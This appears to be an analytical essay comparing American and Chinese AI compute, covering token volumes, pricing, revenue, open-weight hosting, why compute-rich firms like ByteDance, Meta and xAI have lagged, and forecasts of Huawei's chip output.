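Estimates of how many "digital workers" a stock of chips could run are very uncertain. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* put OpenAI's capacity at about 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The ratio between two countries is more reliable than either total, because the same uncertain conversion from chips to workers applies to both.

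The gap in inference capacity is also larger than the capability gap when both are measured in time. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while its raw arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. The estimate uses an index that also counts memory and the links between chips, both of which have improved a lot in newer chips. If each country's capacity grows 4.6-fold a year, a country with a tenth of another's capacity is 18 months behind, and one with 1/6.2 of it is 14 months behind. Most measured capability lags are three to eight months.

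Even that may overstate China's position. Part of the 4.6-fold growth comes from the newest hardware, which American companies can buy freely but Chinese companies mostly can't. But Li's estimate covers the whole world, so it doesn't show whether Chinese capacity has grown more slowly, or by how much.

### Heim's argument about AI workers

In a 2025 commentary for RAND, Lennart Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones that year and concluded from this kind of arithmetic that Washington shouldn't panic about it. A country short of chips can train one competitive model and then be unable to run it widely. Each use of the model also costs more, and the country has little compute left to try out new models.

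With ten times China's compute, the United States could deploy ten times as many AI workers in fields such as drug discovery, logistics, robotics and AI research. Heim expected the advantage to compound as these workers raised productivity. A chip shortage would also limit China's influence abroad, because China could not serve many foreign users or export advanced chips.

The arithmetic is correct, but the step from having chips to getting work out of them needs testing. If compute limits the use of AI, American companies should be processing far more tokens than Chinese ones. Chinese companies should be turning customers away or charging more, and struggling to sell abroad.

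### Counting tokens

On the first of these, the published figures seem to strongly contradict Heim. ByteDance's Doubao models processed 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, more than ten times as many as a year before, according to 凤凰网's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026). Google recently reported processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its services, or about 104 trillion a day.

| Whose tokens | Date | Tokens per day |
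|---|---|---|
| All services in China | June 2026 | More than 500 trillion |
| ByteDance's Doubao models | June 2026 | 180 trillion |
| Tencent's WorkBuddy, an office agent | Early November 2026 | More than 100 trillion |
| Google, all services | 2026 | About 104 trillion |
| All providers worldwide, by Exponential View's estimate | 2026 | About 440 trillion |

TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) gives a total for China that is higher than the newsletter Exponential View's estimate for the whole world. Token use grows about tenfold a year, so a few months between the two figures could explain some of the discrepancy, but the two sources are probably also counting different things.

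ByteDance and Google make the fairest comparison, because each figure covers one large company's models and the dates are probably close. ByteDance's token count is 1.7 times Google's, but that doesn't mean ByteDance uses more compute. Many of Google's tokens come from search summaries, which a small model can write, and nobody outside the companies knows the average size of the models behind either figure. A tenfold difference in active parameters would outweigh the difference in tokens several times over.

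WorkBuddy's figure is even harder to use. WorkBuddy has about 10 million daily users, so each averages some 10 million tokens a day, more than anyone writes or reads. An agent sends its instructions, documents and earlier steps back to the model with every new step, and the count probably includes them each time. The chips can reuse most of this from the KV cache, with very little arithmetic. *AgentX* (Quilici et al.), a benchmark of inference speed, reports a cache hit rate above 95% in its agent sessions. WorkBuddy also runs on models from DeepSeek and others, so those developers may include some of the same tokens in their own counts.

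Serving many tokens doesn't necessarily require many chips. If all of ByteDance's traffic went to a model like Kimi K2.6, with eight prompt tokens for every answer token and demand spread evenly over the day, ByteDance would need about 580 racks, or 42,000 GB200s, by Epoch AI's estimates. Peak hours and long contexts would raise that number considerably. Still, the average top-five Chinese developer should have the equivalent of 130,000 B300s by the end of this year, so a chip shortage would not necessarily stop a Chinese company from running a mid-sized model for hundreds of millions of people.

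### Prices and queues

Chinese models are much cheaper to use, even though shortages should also push up prices. 虎嗅网's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026) reports Rhodium Group's finding that a standard task costs $0.04 to $0.50 on most leading Chinese models, against $2 to $4 on the strongest Claude models. These figures follow a round of Chinese price rises earlier in the year.

Those rises are consistent with a shortage, as is Moonshot's decision to stop taking new subscribers after releasing K3. But American companies ration too. Anthropic has cut users' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times. Epoch AI thinks demand for tokens is growing by about 10 times a year while the capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows by 3.4 times, so queues are likely in both countries. A queue forms when a company has sold more than it can deliver, so a company with ten times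 as many chips as a rival and twenty times as many customers would have the longer queue.

Tencent's fall in investment is better evidence that limited access to chips has held Chinese companies back. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* found that Tencent's investment fell during 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips, while Alibaba, which can produce its own chips and has better access to data centres abroad, was less affected.

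Low prices don't prove that Chinese companies have compute to spare, because American prices include more profit. Moonshot charges $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, and GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI has half of its price left after serving costs, while Moonshot has almost nothing left. If so, GPT-5.5 costs less than four times as much to serve as Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 also scores 8 points lower on the ECI.

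### Revenue

China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) reports Rhodium Group's annualized revenue estimates from September, which multiply the latest month's revenue by twelve.

| Company | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | $1 billion |
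| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |
| DeepSeek | $0.5 billion |

The revenue ratio is therefore about ten to one, the same as the compute ratio. The match is probably a coincidence, not evidence of Heim's tenfold workforce. The American total leaves out Google and every other company, and the figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of access to their models, not all their AI business. More importantly, if a Chinese company charges a tenth as much per task as an American one, it does the same number of tasks for a tenth of the revenue.

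Chinese users mostly get AI free or nearly free. The Doubao app has more than 200 million daily users but took in less than a million yuan (about $150,000) a day in the first half of 2026, according to a report cited by 凤凰网. WorkBuddy earns more, with annualized revenue above $500 million, but it processes 100 trillion tokens a day, so its revenue is only about 1.4 cents per million tokens.

Chinese and US chatbots differ more in what subscribers pay than in the share of users who pay. According to 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, an account of Epoch AI's research on Chinese AI companies, about 6% of users paid for MiniMax's apps in 2025, compared with 5% for ChatGPT. A subscription to Z.ai's chatbot costs roughly 79 yuan, or $12, compared with $20 for ChatGPT Plus, and some Chinese subscriptions cost even less. MiniMax's gross margin on its consumer apps was 4.7%.

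So revenue shows that customers will pay a lot for American models, but it is a poor guide to how many AI workers each country has now. It does affect how many each will have later. Rhodium Group expects China's AI investment to double this year to $139 billion, which is still only 15 to 20% of the American level. Chip supply limits that investment, and so does money, because the companies' AI revenue falls far short of what they spend.

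### Chinese models on American chips

Open weights let Chinese developers reach customers abroad despite a shortage of chips, because those customers can run the models on somebody else's hardware. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, counts at least 16 companies based outside China that offer DeepSeek's latest model, including Amazon. American companies such as Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks serve Chinese models from data centres full of American chips. The American advantage in compute thus helps Chinese models spread. Bresnick still sees this problem after the November rule on remote access, which was aimed at Chinese companies renting chips.

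When a Chinese developer releases a model's weights, most of the revenue from serving the model goes to other companies. On August 26, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash and began offering the model at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers choose among providers. Other companies were offering it within hours. There were 12 a day later and 26 by September 15, eight of which charged less than Z.ai. Over those 20 days, total use of the model grew by 17%, but Z.ai's share of it fell from 88% to 22%, 张 reports. By the same account, DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models. If so, demand for those models is about twelve times what DeepSeek's revenue suggests.

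Moonshot is trying to earn more from the companies that host K3. Its licence requires any company that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million a year to negotiate a commercial agreement, and it has reportedly asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their K3 revenue. Goldman Sachs thinks Chinese developers more generally could charge clouds for hosting their open-weight models (Dina, 2026, *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*). It isn't clear whether developers can enforce such licences, because nobody has established whether copyright covers a model's weights.

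Who gains from this depends on the goal of deployment. If the goal is income and control over the infrastructure, American companies are making good money from Chinese models, and Washington could in principle order them to stop. Heim also cared about influence abroad, which China gains because customers build products around Kimi or DeepSeek regardless of who owns the chips. 虎嗅网 notes that Moonshot has bought a billboard on the motorway from San Francisco airport into Silicon Valley to reach engineers who may never pay it anything.

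### Would more chips mean more work done?

The agent example assumed equal models, and the result can reverse without that assumption. Li and Bye calculate that the chips in their projection could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, roughly 11 to 57 times as many as on the most capable models. With a tenth of America's hardware, China could therefore run at least as many agents on V4 Pro as the United States could on the most capable models.

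The United States could run V4 as well, and would then regain its tenfold lead. American companies choose larger models because their customers pay for the extra capability. An efficient model also doesn't always finish a job with less compute. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, constructed price indices from 21,024 posted prices and found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Kimi K3, for example, cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8 on Artificial Analysis's office tasks. Chinese models are cheaper per task in Rhodium Group's data, which suggests that the saving is often real, but it can't all come from needing fewer operations.

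Many users don't need frontier models. Someone who wants a letter rewritten may not notice a lag of six months, and small models keep getting better at such tasks. Programmers are more likely to need frontier models. Epoch AI cites reports that some Apple engineers may use up to $300 of tokens a day. That buys about five times as many tokens from Kimi K2.6 as from Claude Opus 4.7, but a company willing to spend that much on one engineer will usually pay for the model that wastes less of the engineer's time. If the most valuable work goes to the largest models, a chip shortage will hurt China most in that work, and the effect will be hard to see in token counts because chat and search dominate them.

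Ramez Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that running many agents in parallel will make AI dramatically more capable. This is a better objection to hopes for a breakthrough on one hard problem than to Heim's argument, because most of Heim's AI workers would be doing separate jobs, such as handling individual insurance claims, and wouldn't need to cooperate.

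But they need an insurer that will let them handle the claims, and that limit may have little to do with chips. 吕 (2026) writes in *字节、腾讯同时披露核心数据，AI办公进入实战期* that getting companies in China to pay for productivity software has always been difficult. Individuals still account for most use of office agents there. ByteDance's Doubao Work reached annualized revenue of 2 billion yuan (about $300 million) in three months, but largely because it could sell to existing customers of Feishu, ByteDance's office software. Z.ai used to earn most of its money by installing models for government agencies, state firms and banks. It cut that business from 74% of revenue in 2025 to 13.5% in the first half of 2026, because each installation took so much work to deliver and maintain that growth brought few savings.

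American companies face the same question on a larger scale. Li and Bye warn that demand may not keep up with the chips already on order, which would leave a glut of agents. The United States would then have ten times China's capacity but far less than ten times its output. Heim's argument depends on customers finding work for the extra agents. The strongest sign so far that they can is the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which was running at $105 billion a year in September.

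## Why firms with more compute do not always have better models

Pilz and Khan project that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, will have about ten times as much compute for its AI models as DeepSeek at the end of 2026. That is roughly the ratio of US to Chinese compute, yet ByteDance has no clear lead over its smaller Chinese rivals. Meta and xAI have also built disappointing models with enormous numbers of chips. A company can waste its compute, give it to another business or use it for a product that the usual benchmarks don't test. But the companies that usually lead, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all have a great deal of compute, and no company with as little as DeepSeek has overtaken them.

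### ByteDance, Meta and DeepSeek compared

Pilz and Khan expect ByteDance's model team, Seed, to have about 350,000 B300-equivalents at the end of 2026 (180,000 to 690,000). They expect DeepSeek to have about 35,000 (20,000 to 64,000), and OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.8 million each.

If all four firms used their compute equally well and the frontier's effective compute grew 30-fold a year, Seed would be about six months behind OpenAI and DeepSeek about 14, which would put Seed about eight months ahead of DeepSeek. Even with the lowest estimate of Seed's compute and the highest of DeepSeek's, Seed would lead by almost four months.

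DeepSeek has done much better than that. CAISI put its V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. (The chip projections are for the end of the year, so the comparison is approximate.)

| | ByteDance | Meta | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for the model team | 350,000 B300-equivalents, end of 2026 | About 430,000 B300-equivalents, end of 2025 | 35,000 B300-equivalents, end of 2026 |
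| Spending | Considering $70 billion of capital spending in 2026 | Hundreds of billions of dollars committed to AI infrastructure | $5.6 million for V3's final run, total undisclosed |
| Staff | Reportedly lost more than 70 people from Seed in a year | Hired stars on packages reportedly worth up to hundreds of millions | Pays junior researchers $100,000 to $200,000 a year |
| Early 2025 to early 2026 | Top Chinese model on Arena, March 2026 | Llama 4 flopped, April 2025 | R1 matched o1, January 2025 |
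| Later in 2026 | Behind Chinese rivals in programming | Tied for second on the Artificial Analysis index, October | V4 Pro about eight months behind, April |
| Release strategy | Mostly closed | Open until 2025, best models now closed | Open-weight |

### ByteDance's uneven record

ByteDance's Seed team released its language model Seed 2.0 in February 2026. In March, Arena listed it as Dola-Seed-2.0 and ranked it above every other Chinese model, 39 points behind Claude Opus 4.6. This ranking is evidence against the claim that ByteDance underperforms.

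Programmers were less impressed by ByteDance's Seed 2.0. *字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型* (陈 and 高, 2026) reports that the model got a muted response, while many people saw Z.ai's GLM-5, released at almost the same time, as the first Chinese model comparable to Claude Opus. GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 were both clearly better than Seed 2.0 at programming.

These results are compatible. Most Arena visitors are chatting, and ByteDance has a strong incentive to be good at chat because more than 200 million people use its Doubao chatbot every day. People inside the company praised Seed 2.0 for handling the surge in consumer use over the Spring Festival. But in the same weeks, Anthropic was winning over programmers and businesses, and large Chinese companies realized they had missed the start of that market.

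Zhu Wenjia, one of the managers of ByteDance's Seed, said in December that a fairly obvious gap remained between ByteDance and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic (邓 and 张, 2026, *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线*). In July, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, had told Seed's staff that he could accept trailing the industry for a while.

A lack of chips is a poor explanation for why ByteDance trails Z.ai or Moonshot. 陈 and 高 describe ByteDance as having more chips than any other Chinese AI company, and it rents additional chips abroad. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) traces one batch of these rented chips to a data centre in Norway run by the British company Nscale. A Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. ByteDance's managers were considering capital spending of $70 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2027, four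 times the 2025 level.

The way ByteDance organizes its work may be part of the problem. It has traditionally had several teams work on the same idea and kept the best result. In 2016 it launched three short-video apps at once, including Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. That approach suits apps, which are cheap to build, but is expensive for large models. If three teams shared Seed's chips equally, each would have only 3.3 times as much compute as DeepSeek, and the predicted lead would fall from eight months to four.

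How far Seed split its chips this way isn't public, but ByteDance's leaders evidently think internal competition has become a problem. 陈 and 高 report that the leaders have been pushing to end it and pool resources. In August, Seed's foundation-model team created four departments, for pretraining data, reinforcement learning, work products and chat products, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026).

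But the same company made one of the world's best video models by using more compute. In 2025, most developers thought larger-scale pretraining would improve video models little. ByteDance spent more on it anyway, and in February 2026 it released Seedance 2.0, a 200-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. 陈 and 高 say people quickly recognized it as the strongest video model in the world, though its core algorithm team had only about a dozen people.

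ByteDance can use its chips to build a leading model, at least when a small group can do most of the work. Large language models need more varied data, harder engineering and closer cooperation between departments. A former Seed employee told 陈 and 高 that ByteDance's culture might not suit innovation but was very good at solving set problems.

### ByteDance's refusal to distil

ByteDance also gave up distillation, a shortcut that its Chinese rivals allegedly use. Zhang told staff in July that distilling Claude could bring Seed closer to Anthropic but would make Anthropic very hard to overtake. ByteDance was not among the six Chinese companies that American agencies accused of distillation in September.

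According to Zhu, a team that adds several trillion tokens of another model's output during post-training improves its own model quickly, but can no longer tell whether its pretraining was any good. It also doesn't learn how to make such data. Zhu also expects this shortcut to become less useful, because future models may do more of their reasoning without writing it out as readable text.

If distillation cuts the compute a company needs by a factor of three, refusing to distill would set it back about four months, or half of Seed's predicted lead over DeepSeek. Refusing to distill is a less certain explanation for Seed 2.0's reception, because the model came out five months before Zhang's speech and it isn't clear when the policy began.

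Making the data yourself takes a lot of compute. Zhu cited industry guesses that the leading American companies pretrain on nearly 200 trillion tokens, at least half of them synthetic. Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips, Shuns Shortcuts* explains that 100 trillion usable synthetic tokens may require generating 1,000 trillion, because most aren't good enough. With a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, that would take:

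1,000 trillion × 74 billion ≈ 7.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is 22 times the compute used to pretrain V3 and slightly more than Epoch AI's speculative estimate for training GPT-5. DeepSeek would struggle to pay for that much, but ByteDance might be able to, so ByteDance's compute could matter more in a few years than it has so far.

### Meta after Llama 4

Meta's earlier Llama models had made it the best-known developer of open-weight AI, but Llama 4, released in April 2025, got terrible reviews. Meta also admitted using special unreleased versions of the model to get better benchmark scores, according to *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026).

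In response, Meta paid $14.3 billion in June 2025 for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its first chief AI officer. Wang and Mark Zuckerberg then recruited researchers from rivals for a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

The new unit rebuilt Meta's training methods and released Muse Spark in April 2026. It was competitive with the best American models on many tests but weaker at programming and long tasks. It scored 89.5% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, compared with 94.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

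By July the updated Muse Spark 1.1 was sixth on Arena's text ranking, 15 points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. In September, a preview of version 1.3 came third on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index (24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026)). Muse Wonder Full followed in October with a score of 56. This put it above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, reports Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*. (The index seems to have changed between September and October, since Meta's stronger model has the lower score, so the rankings are more useful than the numbers.)

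Meta released its first reasoning model, Muse Spark, 19 months after OpenAI announced o1, whereas DeepSeek took four months. Meta had far more compute than DeepSeek throughout, so a shortage of chips can't explain the delay. Meta must have either prioritized other work or tried to build a reasoning model earlier and failed.

Meta says Muse Spark's methods reach the level of Llama 4 Maverick, its earlier model, with less than a tenth of the compute. This is a less dramatic recovery than it sounds, because a company that only kept up with sixfold annual progress would have achieved most of that gain in the year between the two models. Some of the rest probably came from catching up on reasoning.

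Meta replaced people and methods and also used more compute, so its recovery doesn't show how much each change contributed. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) dates the overhaul to 14 months before the October release and says the new models were trained at Prometheus, a gigawatt-scale data centre. A poorer company could have hired a better research director, but it couldn't have built Prometheus.

Meta also compared Muse Wonder Full with the smaller Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks it had targeted in post-training and tasks it hadn't. When the two models scored the same on the targeted tasks, the bigger one did better on the others. This is suggestive at best, because Meta chose both sets of tasks and was advertising the bigger model. But if the result holds more widely, a small model with carefully chosen post-training can look closer to the frontier on benchmarks than it is on new work.

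### Grok 4 as a check

Training compute is a stricter test than a company's total compute, because it excludes the compute used to serve adverts or customers. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had the largest training runs in Epoch AI's December 2025 data.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, March update | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 136.5 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
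| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |

Grok 4 took almost eight times as much compute to train as GPT-5. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rise about 9 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so Grok 4 should have scored 8 points higher, but it scored 2.6 points lower. GPT-5's release a month later explains about one point of the difference. Allowing for that, Grok 4 performed as if xAI had trained it with only a tenth of the compute.

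Both FLOP figures are speculative, but the conclusion would hold even if they were fairly far off. If Grok 4 used only a third of its estimated compute, it would still have used two and a half times as much as GPT-5. The estimate for Grok 3 is firmer. That model used about 100 times as much compute as V3 and scored 2 points higher.

xAI seems to have put an unusually large share of its chips into final runs. At a quarter of their rated speed, 100,000 H100s would need nearly four months to do 5 × 10²⁶ operations. SpaceX's AI division had only about a third as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, yet Grok 4's run was far bigger than GPT-5's. OpenAI may have used the difference to test more ideas and make better data.

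The compute did help, though. Grok 4 scored slightly higher than OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released earlier that year. Getting that close to the top was impressive for a company founded in 2023, even though it used its compute inefficiently.

### Chips that the model team never gets

A common explanation for these mismatches is that large technology companies use many of their chips for advertising, recommendations and cloud customers. Microsoft and Amazon are among the world's largest owners of AI chips, but Epoch AI notes that their own AI labs appear much less advanced than Google's or Meta's.

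That makes ownership a bad predictor of model quality. The difference between owning compute and using it explains Microsoft and Amazon well, since much of their compute trains and runs other companies' models. It explains less about Meta, whose AI lab had about a million H100-equivalents of its own at the end of 2025, nearly as many as Anthropic. ByteDance's figure is a projection for its AI lab, Seed, so it shouldn't include chips for TikTok's recommendations either. The difference also doesn't explain Grok 4.

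Seed presumably uses many of its chips to serve customers. 陈 and 高 report that video and image models account for more than half of the tokens that ByteDance's Doubao models process, so ByteDance's large token count is weaker evidence about its language models than it first appears.

### People

The differences that remain after excluding chips used elsewhere must come largely from how people use the rest. DeepSeek doesn't attract talent by paying more. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, roughly twice what their counterparts at DeepSeek earn, even after adjusting for lower prices in China.

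A richer company can therefore take away some of a small company's advantage by hiring its researchers. Zhang personally recruited Guo Daya, a core researcher at DeepSeek, to lead Seed's work on programming. Seed has lost people too. DoNews' *字节Seed* lists an April 2026 report that more than 70 had left within a year, about 30 of them for Tencent.

ByteDance's weakness was more likely in choosing which ideas to pursue at full scale, and when, than in the quality of its researchers' ideas. Its Seed team published Hyper-Connections, a way of carrying information between a model's layers along several parallel paths, in 2024, and DeepSeek later built on it. Seed also released VeRL, now one of the main open-source systems for reinforcement learning on language models.

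Seed has tried to protect long-term research from that problem by setting up Seed Edge, a group created in 2025 whose researchers have no performance reviews. One result was Ouro, a model that passes its input through the same layers several times to do more computation with the same parameters. Almost a year later, reports said that GPT-6 Astra used a similar design. If those reports are right, ByteDance had a valuable idea early, but OpenAI was the first to build a frontier model with it.

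### Different products

Companies also want different things from their models. Meta planned to put Muse Spark into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, and its main new product is a personal agent that people can message like a friend (Meta, *Introducing Muse*, 2026). For these uses, a cheap model that handles everyday tasks may be more useful than a slow one that excels at competition mathematics.

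Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) reports that Muse Ember scored 36 at $0.14 per task, while Muse Wonder scored 44 at $6.95. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 33 at $0.60. Meta had the more efficient small model on this test, which doesn't fit the idea that rich companies are careless with compute.

ByteDance has a good reason to invest in video because it owns some of the world's biggest video apps. In July it released Seedance 2.5, which makes clips of up to 30 seconds and accepts up to 30 reference images, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). This video work doesn't raise a score on the ECI. Zhang has also told Seed not to let programming determine its plans, because he expects larger opportunities elsewhere.

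Release strategy also affects what outsiders notice. DeepSeek publishes its best models, so anyone can test them and other companies distribute them. Meta used to do the same but now keeps its best models closed, although in August it released open weights for Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse (Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026)).

Different aims are a better explanation for ByteDance's lag than for Meta's in 2025 or xAI's, because Meta and xAI intended Llama 4 and Grok 4 to be strong general models. But ByteDance's leaders also say they want to reach the limits of machine intelligence, so they almost certainly care about being behind.

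### The best of many small laboratories

People talk about DeepSeek because it succeeded. China has many other AI companies with few chips, and hardly anyone outside the field hears about the ones whose models were mediocre. Comparing ByteDance with whichever small company is doing best at the time therefore makes small companies look more efficient than they are.

A simple model gives an idea of the effect. Suppose ten companies have the same amount of compute, and the amount of capability each gets from it depends partly on luck. Let one standard deviation of luck double a company's effective compute. On average, the luckiest of ten is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so it seems to have:

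2^1.54 ≈ 2.9 times the effective compute of a typical company

That could turn a tenfold disadvantage into one of 3.4, and an eight-month lag into one of about four. No unusual talent is needed.

But the American frontier is also the best of several companies. The luckiest of five is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, a factor of 2.2. The net advantage from having ten companies in China and five in the United States is therefore only a factor of 1.3, or about a month of progress. Selection can explain much of why DeepSeek looks so good next to ByteDance, but little of why China is so close to the United States. (The doubling is an assumption. Greater luck would increase both effects.)

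The lead among Chinese AI companies has changed several times since 2025, which suggests that luck, or at least timing, matters. If one company had found a lasting way to do without compute, it should have stayed ahead. DeepSeek had China's best model in January 2025. By July, Alibaba had Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which scored higher on the ECI than DeepSeek's V3.2 did in December. Seed led the Chinese models on Arena in March 2026, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 became China's strongest model that summer.

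DeepSeek's results also look like regression to the mean. R1 was only two and a half months of progress behind o1, whereas V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. However, these measurements come from different tests, and R1 benefited from arriving when reinforcement learning was new and took little compute. V4 Pro was also closer to the frontier than the 14-month gap expected from its compute, so DeepSeek probably has some skill as well as luck.

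### Rich laggards, but no poor leaders

Several companies with a lot of compute have had mediocre models, including Meta in 2025 and arguably ByteDance now. But no company with a small fraction of the leaders' compute has had the leading model. DeepSeek came closest with R1, which matched a model that OpenAI had already released. We would expect this if leading requires both a lot of compute and good judgement in using it.

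Compute can be a result of success as well as a cause. Anthropic can rent so many chips partly because customers pay for Claude, and investors fund companies that already have good models. A ranking of firms by compute would then resemble a ranking by model quality even if chips contributed little to quality, so the resemblance doesn't prove that more compute produces better models.

Meta and xAI help answer the objection that firms with more compute do not always have better models, since both had their chips before they had a leading model. xAI got near the top by using far more compute than its rivals, and Meta got there about a year after starting again. Their money also bought researchers and data, but DeepSeek had excellent researchers too and has not done the same.

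Epoch AI concludes that compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, and that efficiency probably can't make up for having a tenth of the compute. ByteDance's leaders seem to agree. After Seed 2.0's disappointing reception, they began discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters, nearly twice the size of Kimi K3. The plan is at an early stage, and someone close to Seed told 陈 and 高 it was like a gamble.

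## Whether further scaling will widen the capability gap

If American and Chinese companies increase their compute at the same rate, a tenfold ratio stays tenfold and Chinese models' lag stays about the same. The lag grows if the ratio grows, if Chinese companies lose access to the leaders' methods and outputs, or if the leaders' extra compute starts to speed up their research. Forecasts of chip supply point to a larger ratio by the end of 2028. How much larger depends mostly on whether Chinese companies can keep renting chips abroad.

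### Ratios of 10, 30 and 100

The lag in years is ln R / ln g, where R is the compute ratio and g is the yearly growth of the leader's effective compute. If methods improve sixfold a year, g is 30 when training compute grows fivefold a year, 15 when it grows 2.5-fold (the recent pace of chip sales), and 6 when it doesn't grow.

| Compute ratio | Lag at g = 30 | Lag at g = 15 | Lag at g = 6 | Gap in ECI points |
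|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 months | 10 months | 15 months | 9 |
| 30 | 12 months | 15 months | 23 months | 13 |
| 100 | 16 months | 20 months | 31 months | 18 |

Even a hundredfold compute ratio only doubles the lag in months. The resulting 18-point capability gap is still large, equal to three-quarters of the difference between the first GPT-4 and GPT-5. If scaling slowed in both countries, the lag in months would grow while the gap in points stayed the same, because the trailing country would take longer to gain the same number of points.

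Most measured lags are shorter than the eight months in the first row, because distillation and other advantages help the followers. The formula is therefore more useful for estimating changes in the lag than the lag itself. At g = 30, tripling the ratio adds about four months to the lag, whatever it was before.

Any widening would be hard to see at first. If American compute tripled every year and Chinese compute doubled, the lag would grow by only 1.4 months a year, which is less than a single Chinese release can change it. Epoch AI guesses that the overall compute gap has changed little so far and that this is why the capability gap hasn't changed much either, although the gap in training compute has grown somewhat.

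The compute ratio between leading American and Chinese companies can also grow while the national ratio stays fixed. OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute grew during 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the top American labs may take much more of the total. If they doubled their share and their Chinese rivals didn't, the lag would grow by more than two months, even if the world's supply of chips stayed the same.

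### How many chips China can make

In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips this year and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output would equal 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls on them took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will have Chinese HBM, and half of the total will use a slower kind of memory instead.

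With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Counting only Chinese HBM in both years, Huawei's share rises from about 0.5% to 1%. The 4% figure for the earlier year is higher because it also includes chips with foreign or slower memory.

Epoch AI splits the gap into memory supply and computing power per gigabyte of memory. This year Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power out of each gigabyte, for a combined gap of about 200 times. By 2028 the factors are 11 and 9, for a combined gap of about 100 times. China's memory makers catch up considerably, but Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte grows.

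*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 study for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also compared single chips, using Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans. Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's best at the time and would be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so its leading chipmaker, SMIC, fits only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC does.

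A seventeenfold gap between chips doesn't mean a seventeenfold gap between countries, because a country's total computing power also depends on how many chips it makes, imports and rents, and on what they cost. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's B300 costs about $40,000, and Huawei's 950DT might cost $20,000. At those prices, the B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

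These forecasts allow a rough projection of the ratio at the end of 2028. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If Nvidia's yearly output rises from 23 million to nearly 100 million, Nvidia will add about 170 million in three years. The assumed US share of the total is 72%, the share Epoch AI finds for chips sold since 2022. China starts with 1.2 million legally imported or domestically made H100-equivalents and about 660,000 smuggled ones, and Huawei adds perhaps 2.8 million.

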